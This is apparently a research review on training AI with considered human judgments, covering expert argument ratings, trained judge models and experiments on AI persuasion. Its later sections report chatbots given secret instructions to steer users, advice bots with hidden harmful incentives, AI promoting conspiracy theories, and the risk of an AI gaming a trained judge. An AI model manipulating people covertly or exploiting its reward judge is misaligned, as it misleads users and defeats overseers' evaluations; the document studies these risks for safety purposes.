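The proposal needs extra time to help the stronger argument more than the weaker one, as it did here. If extra time had simply made people more tolerant, it would have helped both arguments equally. An AI would have been rewarded for writing the stronger argument if it had been trained on the slower verdicts, but not if it had been trained on the quick ones. The result also fits Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with arguments for a compulsory exam, although those students had a personal reason to think carefully.

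The experiment tested only one story and one pair of arguments. Both arguments defended the same side, so it doesn't show whether people given more time would also prefer a strong argument to a weak one when they already accept the conclusion, as a panel judging an essay may.

In the paper's other experiment, Paxton and colleagues found that people who took the reflection test before judging moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers, meaning answers that favoured the greater good. But Byrd lists a 2017 replication attempt among the studies that didn't find the expected link between reflection and moral judgment. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Reflection therefore doesn't move moral opinion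 in a consistent direction, so developers couldn't check that a panel had reflected properly by looking at which way its members' opinions moved.

### Order and wording

Good reflection should also make people less sensitive to things that don't matter. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case and other ways of describing it. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and typically took about twice as long as the rest, for example 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case.

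The first cases were trolley problems, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone pushes a hiker in front of it. Participants rated these actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated Switch 3.2 (slightly good) when they saw it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they saw it after Push. They gave the two cases the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

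Reflection changed people's verdicts. Of those told to reflect, 39% gave the actions in Push and a similar case the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected the verdicts of both groups equally. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small reduction in this effect.

Wording also affected the philosophers' answers, and again reflection made no detectable difference to the effect. Some participants read about a disaster that would kill 800 people unless someone acted. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. On the first such question they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the text mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned lives saved.

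One possible defence of these answers is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had as strong an effect on the second question, but answers to that question shifted towards the answer favoured by the wording people had seen first.

These participants reflected briefly and alone. A group might do better on the disaster problem, because any member can show the others that saving 200 out of 800 means letting 600 die, but no member can show which trolley case people ought to consider first. For essays, organisers can have half of the panels read one essay first and half the other. This cancels the order effect on average but doesn't make any single panel's verdict more reliable. Organisers have less control over wording because the AI chooses it. A system that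 learned to describe its preferred policy in terms of lives saved could gain much more support without changing its argument, and asking the judges to think carefully might not prevent this. To check for this effect, organisers could have someone rewrite the essay in terms of deaths for half of the panels and see whether the score changes.

### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses in California. About half read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, which argues that the taste of meat can't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could watch a film on the subject. The rest did the same with an article on giving to charity. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week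 later, 43% of the students assigned the meat article agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those assigned the charity article.

Students may answer a questionnaire the way they think their teachers want, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have bought a little less meat for at least several weeks. The receipts don't show whether this change later reversed, as the Dallas voters' changes of opinion did.

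Students who condemned factory farming on the questionnaire bought only slightly less meat, according to their receipts, than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.13). In a separate test, the researchers gave students meal vouchers and found no effect, though only a third of the students used the vouchers.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among students who took the class, and again didn't fall among those who hadn't. This time the researchers also asked for opinions beforehand, and agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Half of the discussion groups began with a film that included footage from factory farms, but it made no detectable difference to opinions, so the reading and discussion were apparently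 enough to change them.

Opinions shifted substantially but hardly converged. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rose from −0.15 to 0.48, while the standard deviation fell only from 1.66 to 1.61. The chance that two randomly chosen students were on the same side of the question fell from 53% before the class to 50% after it. If a panel changed its mind like this, it would give developers a different verdict, but another panel would be no more likely to agree with it.

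Some of the change in students' opinions may have come from their teaching assistants. In the first experiment, agreement ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. With about 60 students each, nine equally persuasive assistants would typically differ by up to 19 points by chance, so the 32-point range suggests that the assistant mattered. The second experiment found no clear differences between assistants overall. But students whose assistants said they were vegetarians scored half a point higher on a combined measure of opposition to eating meat than students whose assistants said they weren't, which is about as much as the average student's opinion changed during the experiment. The assistants chose whether to mention their diet, so the comparison is weak, but it is a good reason to keep a panel's moderators from revealing their opinions.

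An argument can also fail to persuade for reasons unrelated to its quality. Students who read about charity were less inclined to give up luxuries than students who read about meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the charity reading may have annoyed students or made them realise how much they would have to give up.

Every group that discussed meat read the same article, so neither experiment shows whether a worse argument would have changed as many minds. Researchers could test this by combining the class with the method of Paxton and colleagues. They could give half of the groups Rachels's article and the other half a version with the same conclusion and equally good prose but a flawed step, such as a premise that begs the question. If the flawed version changed as many minds, an AI trained on the students' verdicts would get no extra reward for fixing the flaw.

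## Collecting considered ratings from experts and training on them

The students in these classes had to decide what they thought about eating meat, but nobody asked them to look for a flawed step in Rachels's article. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, and the AI company Anthropic have had experts look for such flaws in arguments. Their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), is the closest existing thing to a collection of considered judgments for training an AI. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) count 1,461 arguments against 560 texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. Experts have given these arguments 2,140 ratings.

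### What the experts rate

The experts rate critiques of a text rather than the text's conclusion. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often regard the same arguments as important. A specific text also makes critiques easier to rate, because raters can see which objections it has already answered.

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much the text would lose if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes them. The product of these two scores is the share of confidence that a reader convinced by the text should lose. If both are 0.5, the reader should become a quarter less confident. The other scores cover correctness, clarity, padding, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality. Raters give no credit for appeals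 to authority, and they don't mark a critique down for making a point they already knew.

One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique objects that calling all her beliefs true already assumes that people ought to do whatever she thinks they should. The experts gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

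Raters sometimes can't rate an argument without deciding who is right. For example, if a text depends on the claim that it is rational to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique simply denies that claim, the raters have to take a side.

### Whether discussion changed the ratings

To see how well experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores. Two more people rated some of the critiques. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in two meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed.

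The researchers measured how far apart two sets of scores were on a scale where 0 means identical, giving the overall score half of the weight. These were the distances from the average of everyone's final scores:

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 | 0.169 |

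The final ratings were bound to look better on this measure because the average is calculated from them. But the experts also agreed fairly well without the meetings. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

Much of the improvement may not require discussion. Before the meetings, Cooper went back over most of her ratings alone. The distance between her ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, which is close to what the group reached after talking. Changes in the scoring rules may explain some of this, since she had rated many of the critiques under earlier versions. She could also consult ratings by language models, but she felt they added little to rereading. Waiting a minute made no clear difference to ordinary people's judgments about Wanda and the clock, so an expert with detailed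 instructions may benefit more from reconsidering.

Most large disagreements arose because raters interpreted a text or critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. Discussion reduced nearly all of these disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed on a critique's strength even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

Three disagreements remained large. One concerned a text arguing that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique objected that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The raters couldn't agree on how compelling this comparison was, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Similar disagreement is likely over how much a pig's suffering matters. Such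 disagreements were rare in this test, but the raters were a handful of researchers with similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group might have disagreed more. Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model trained on LMCA learns mainly to predict one person's judgment.

### The ceiling for models

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The researchers estimate from the experts' disagreements that even ideal ratings would score only about 85. Since 0.85 squared is about 0.72, this estimate implies that about 28% of the variation in the experts' ratings is noise. Even a model that judges arguments better than the experts would face this ceiling, because it would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong.

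LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three tests. Another 20% comes from a test of consistency, which requires no human verdict on the questions themselves. For example, a model shouldn't think it more probable that A and B are both true than that A is. The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory that have correct answers. The researchers leave out a further 130 questions about which approach to decision theory a model favours. The highest realistic score on the whole index is then

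0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year. After that, developers would need more reliable human ratings to tell whether models were still improving.

### What a considered label costs

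If every rater attended every meeting, the discussions took between 28 person-hours (four people for seven hours) and 48 (six people for eight hours), or about 0.5 to 0.9 person-hours for each of the 52 critiques. The raters had also given 274 individual ratings, which took another 23 to 69 person-hours at the rate for short texts, 5 to 15 minutes each. Having several experts rate and discuss a critique therefore took about 1 to 2.2 person-hours in total.

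The time participants in a deliberative poll can spend on each question depends on how many questions the weekend covers. In Dallas, 523 people considered 47 proposals in groups of about 13. If each person deliberated for 14 hours, they spent an average of about 18 minutes on each proposal.

| Source of the label | Person-hours per label | Person-hours for 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 0.08 to 0.25 | 8,000 to 25,000 |
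| Four to six experts with discussion | 1 to 2.2 | 100,000 to 220,000 |
| One group in a deliberative poll | 3.9 | 390,000 |
| All 523 people in the poll | 156 | 15.6 million |

At 2,000 hours a year, 100,000 discussed expert ratings would take 50 to 110 working years, which a large AI company could afford. A single poll group's verdict takes only a few times as many hours as an expert rating, and a citizen's hour costs less than an expert's. The poll becomes far more expensive if developers average forty groups for reliability or give each question a whole weekend.

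### A judge trained on the ratings

Developers could avoid most of this cost if a model could learn to predict experts' ratings from a few hundred examples. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The model read a text and a critique, then assigned a probability to each rating from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. The critique's score was the average of the ten ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Training moved the probabilities towards the expert's rating and penalised near misses less than larger errors. The trained model did better than the untrained one on each of five different splits of the data into training and test sets.

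The model improved most at recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written critiques 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of these critiques such a high score.

Finding no failures in only 58 model-written critiques doesn't rule out a failure rate of several per cent. If the true rate were 5%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. At that rate, an AI that wrote 50 worthless critiques and submitted the one the judge liked best would get top marks more than 90% of the time.

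The trained model got better at ranking critiques of the same text, as well as becoming harsher. The researchers measured how often it put two critiques in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily if the expert's ratings were further apart. On one test set, this error fell from 0.111 to 0.076. It fell to 0.053 when they trained on fewer critiques (262 instead of 343) but made four times as many passes through the data.

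A model might still rank critiques better by learning who wrote them. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. To test for this, the researchers rewrote the critiques in different words, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one. When they translated the critiques into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. But in the run with longer training, its error in Mandarin was 0.055, almost as low as in English.

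These tests make it unlikely that the judge relied only on wording. It could still be using a shallow feature that rewriting and translation don't remove, such as the type of objection that models tend to raise. The researchers hadn't yet trained another model to get high scores from this judge. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, with the model exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

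Only about 50 of the arguments in LMCA went through the long group discussion, so this judge learned mostly from careful ratings by one expert. The researchers didn't train a second judge on ratings from the group discussion to see whether it would do better.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated 135 AI-written proposals. For each set of three proposals, four of the researchers first gave ratings alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

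Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a better test than LMCA's, because if two people merely persuade each other, that won't increase their agreement with people who weren't in the conversation. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
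|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% before discussion (76 comparisons) to 68% after (65 comparisons), which could easily be chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, from 53% to 68%, but this compares everyone's first judgments with only the most confident judgments after discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that talking adds something, but this figure comes from only 44 comparisons.

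Keeping only confident judgments also discards most of the data. After discussion, experts were strongly confident in 65 of the 353 comparisons (18%). For the benchmark, the researchers also required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. An AI trained on such labels would learn from the clearest cases, and the philosophical questions that most need considered judgment may rarely produce clear cases.

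A language model sorted 129 of the researchers' disagreements by cause. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct such mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty. Disagreements over weight are more like the disagreement over the person born without legs.

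The researchers may also have needed more time. For every 15 proposals, they spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing, or ten minutes per proposal, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Even at that pace, the work took 90 person-hours, about one hour for each pair in the benchmark.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, choosing the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. All the other models were close to chance, including Opus 5, the highest scorer on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

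The results were poor partly because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, although they, like the experts, were instructed not to focus on this. Showing them examples of the experts' choices helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. A reward model could learn the same rules, and an AI trained on its scores would then write proposals to suit those researchers' tastes. Baig and colleagues didn't train a judge on their ratings, so training might still help, as it did with LMCA.

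### Extending a few ratings

After training on a few hundred ratings, a small model learned to reject bad arguments that it had previously rated highly. This is good evidence that a reward model can extend expert judgment to similar arguments when experts can show each other what is wrong with them. A judge trained this way might well detect that the first pig essay never defends eating pigs. The evidence is much weaker for questions where experts still disagree after discussion, because the model has no shared standard to learn. It would have to copy how one person weighs pigs against children, or average the views of several people.

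Expert time is limited, and a thousand discussed ratings would take about 1,000 to 2,200 person-hours. Developers should save some of those ratings for use during training, because the AI may then produce arguments unlike any the experts have seen. In each round, experts could rate and discuss the 100 arguments that the reward model scores highest. This would take only 100 to 220 person-hours per round, and it would check the reward model where its mistakes do the most harm.

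## Experiments in which an AI takes part in human reflection

The experts who rated critiques of philosophical texts discussed them with each other. A panel judging the pig essays might also want to question the AI that wrote them, ask it for facts, or have it summarise the panel's discussion. This would save time and might leave the panel better informed, but it would also give the AI more ways to influence the verdict. Several recent experiments measure how much an AI can change people's views while they think about a question, and a few also test whether it brings those views closer to the truth.

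### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll does. They took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbot behaviour from four polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the one in Dallas. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each one of twelve topics and one of six popular models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

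*DeliberationBench* instructed the models discussing policy only to keep their name and maker secret. It did not tell them to persuade participants, whom it encouraged to use the chatbot as a discussion partner. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who had them said their views had changed.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both (p = 0.02 for the proposals on American policy and p = 0.01 for those on chatbots). Among people who had talked about travel, there was no sign of a connection with the changes in the poll.

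Those p-values mean that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is strong. An ordinary correlation test on about 30 proposals gives similar p-values when the correlation is a little over 0.4. If the researchers used such a test, the polls account for less than a fifth of the variation in how the chatbots moved opinion. The true correlation is probably stronger, because random error in both sets of averages weakens the measured one.

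Deliberation in the polls had brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together on these proposals, but the chatbot conversations left the gap unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a human opponent to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

### Why matching a poll is not enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that influence like that of a deliberative poll is desirable unless there is reason to think otherwise. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that a poll is a fair way to change minds about them. Using the poll as a standard is a sensible way to avoid choosing the right answers in advance, but matching its results is weak evidence that the chatbot's influence was also fair.

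One problem is that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. If a poll raises support for one proposal by 0.2 points and lowers support for another by 0.2, while a chatbot raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2, the correlation is perfect even though the chatbot changed support ten times as much.

A chatbot can also move people in the poll's direction with bad arguments. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, acknowledge that a model might do this by presenting only one side. The poll's organisers and the model may also have relied on the same reports, and any mistakes in those reports would then move the poll's participants and the chatbot's users the same way. The benchmark also assumes that a second random sample would have changed its mind much as the first did, which is largely untested. When a chatbot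 and a poll change people's views differently, the chatbot may have supplied a fact that the briefing left out.

For these reasons, the researchers want developers to use the benchmark as a warning sign and not as a training target. An AI rewarded for reproducing the polls' results would learn to push people towards those results with whatever arguments worked.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

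Models used to persuade have much larger effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed one of ten British policies by text message with a human or an AI, usually for about a quarter of an hour. They weren't told which they were talking to. They rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how much further these participants' ratings moved than those of people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

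| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters a strong chance of winning. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them studied the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

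The AI's main advantage seems to be quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

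Limiting the AI's length and speed would therefore be an easy way to protect a deliberation panel, but the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion. Giving people a weekend to check the claims might help more, though nobody in this experiment had that opportunity.

When the researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But developers who collected verdicts at the end of the conversation would have rewarded the AI for all 12.9 points.

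The AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

An AI seems to have less of an advantage when a skilled opponent can answer it. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, compete against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates. It won 51.2% of them. Raters generally gave it higher marks than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but not for most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality. Llama 3.1 is weaker than the model in the other experiment, which may explain part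 of the difference in results.

### Covert argument and open conversation

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the normal version, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

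Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert version brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject. This low exposure explains only part of the difference. The researchers estimate the effect on people who did receive the covert arguments at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A few sentences in a conversation about something else are probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

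This is less reassuring for deliberation than for everyday chatbot use, because a panel has to discuss the question it is judging. In a smaller experiment closer to that situation, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.10 standard deviations. An AI that briefs a panel could slant the briefing in the same way, and it wouldn't have to wait for the topic to come up, because the panel would have asked for the briefing.

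The openly persuasive chatbot changed participants' minds even though they rated it as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that talked about autumn. Telling a panel that an AI is trying to make its essay win may therefore do little to reduce the AI's influence.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues introduced PUPPET, a scheme for classifying manipulation by how well the AI hides its influence, which weaknesses it exploits, whether it adapts to the individual, and whose interests it serves. They then had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for advice on personal matters such as careers, money, health and relationships.

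Some participants talked to a version with a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging them to depend on it emotionally, overwork or spend more. Others talked to a version with a benevolent hidden incentive, such as encouraging rest or pointing out cheaper options. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100.

The harmful versions moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. The benevolent versions had no detectable effect in the intended direction, and advice without a hidden incentive moved beliefs by only 1.4 points on average. Harmful advice isn't necessarily more persuasive, because many people may already have agreed with the benevolent statements, and someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. A fairer comparison would need people who started equally far from both conclusions.

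Versions of the AI that received participants' demographic details, values and personality scores were not significantly more persuasive than versions that didn't. Keeping panel members' profiles from the AI is a reasonable precaution, but it may not make the AI much less persuasive.

Screening the AI's text for manipulation may not work well either. Shen and colleagues found that earlier methods of detecting manipulation correlated poorly with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models did better when asked to predict the change directly from the conversation, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Organisers could use such predictions to choose which conversations to review, but an AI could also use them to find the wording that would change a panel's views most.

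### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds by answering that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

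Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Both findings held after Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026, which left 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on people treating a machine as an authority. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello,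 Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events that were still developing.

This is some of the strongest evidence for including AI in reflection. People often have a personal stake in conspiracy theories, yet participants became less convinced of them when the AI responded to the evidence they relied on. A moderator of a twelve-person group could hardly do this for each member.

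But the same method can also make people's beliefs less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly decided whether the AI would argue for it or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. These were the average changes in belief on a 100-point scale:

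| Version of GPT-4o | Fall when arguing against the theory | Rise when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| With its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading arguments as stronger and more informative, although ratings across all the experiments slightly favoured the AI that argued against the conspiracy theories. The instruction removed well over half of the misleading effect, partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. Newer models differ in how they behave by default. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points. Three other leading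 models raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

An AI can mislead people with true statements by leaving out their context, so checking facts doesn't solve the whole problem. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 points when instructed to be accurate and by about 11 without that instruction. This matters for philosophy, where an essay may contain few factual claims. The first pig essay could pass any fact-check, and readers could still miss its weak premise.

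### An AI that drafts the group's statement

An AI can also help a group without arguing for a side. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups write down their opinions on divisive questions. A language model drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

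One reason for interest in such systems is that they could save people time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies take a lot of time. A mediator that summarises everyone's position could let a panel get through more essays in a weekend, or let people take part from home.

A statement that everyone endorses may have very little content, though. All twelve members of the pig panel could agree that needless suffering is wrong and that saving children matters, and still not know which essay is better reasoned. Language models also tend to under-represent minority opinions when they summarise a discussion. If one member noticed that the first essay contains no defence of eating pigs and the summary left this out, the panel could lose its most important discovery.

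The developers trained this mediator to write statements that group members would endorse, so it comes closer than the other systems here to an AI rewarded by the people it influences. But its reward depended on whether members liked the statement rather than whether they reached a better answer, so the drop in disagreement could reflect either good mediation or subtle pressure on the minority.

### Telling informing from steering

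These experiments suggest some practical ways to tell whether an AI is informing people or steering them. The most useful is to assign the AI a side at random, as in the conspiracy experiments, and compare how far it moves people towards the truth with how far it moves them away from it. With the standard GPT-4o, the difference was only 1 point. Telling the model to be accurate increased the difference to more than 6 points, mainly by making it less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories. Measuring only the size of the AI's influence would not have revealed this, since the model was almost equally persuasive against conspiracy theories in both versions.

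On questions without an answer key, organisers could have the AI defend a sound essay to some panels and a flawed version of it to others, adapting the idea of giving students a sound or a flawed version of Rachels's article.

Researchers can also test whether people keep their new opinion after learning how the AI influenced them. In a second conversation at the end of the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, misled participants learned about the deception and saw the false claims rebutted. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. In a later experiment, corrections did not reduce the effect of honest arguments against conspiracy theories. This test resembles the idea that people should endorse their conclusions on reflection, but it also checks whether they know how they reached them.

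The test is less conclusive than it looks, because the correcting AI was a skilled persuader and argued for the true side. In a dispute about how much a pig's suffering matters, a second AI might reverse people's opinions whichever side it took. Organisers would therefore need to tell the panel what the first AI had done without arguing for either side.

### What happens when the verdict trains the AI

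Apart from the mediator, the AI systems in these experiments were ready-made models following instructions, or in one case a model with its safeguards removed. They were not trained on the verdicts from the experiments. No experiment, including the mediator's, tested what happens when developers train an AI on people's considered judgments of an answer and then let it take part in the deliberations that produce those judgments.

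Such training could make an AI more persuasive than these results suggest, because Velez and colleagues used no extra training, which they note can increase persuasiveness. There is also some reason to think that training would favour subtle influence. They had the chatbot answer 437 real opening messages under both the covert and the open instructions, and a reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. An AI trained both to persuade and to score well with this reward model would therefore have learned to be discreet. Velez and colleagues didn't report a comparison with replies that contained no persuasion, so it is unclear whether the reward model would favour covert argument over honest neutrality.

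Hackenburg and colleagues' results also make it doubtful that such training would favour the truth. If people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and more claims persuade them more, then rewarding an AI for changing their minds will teach it to produce more claims, with little penalty for making them up.

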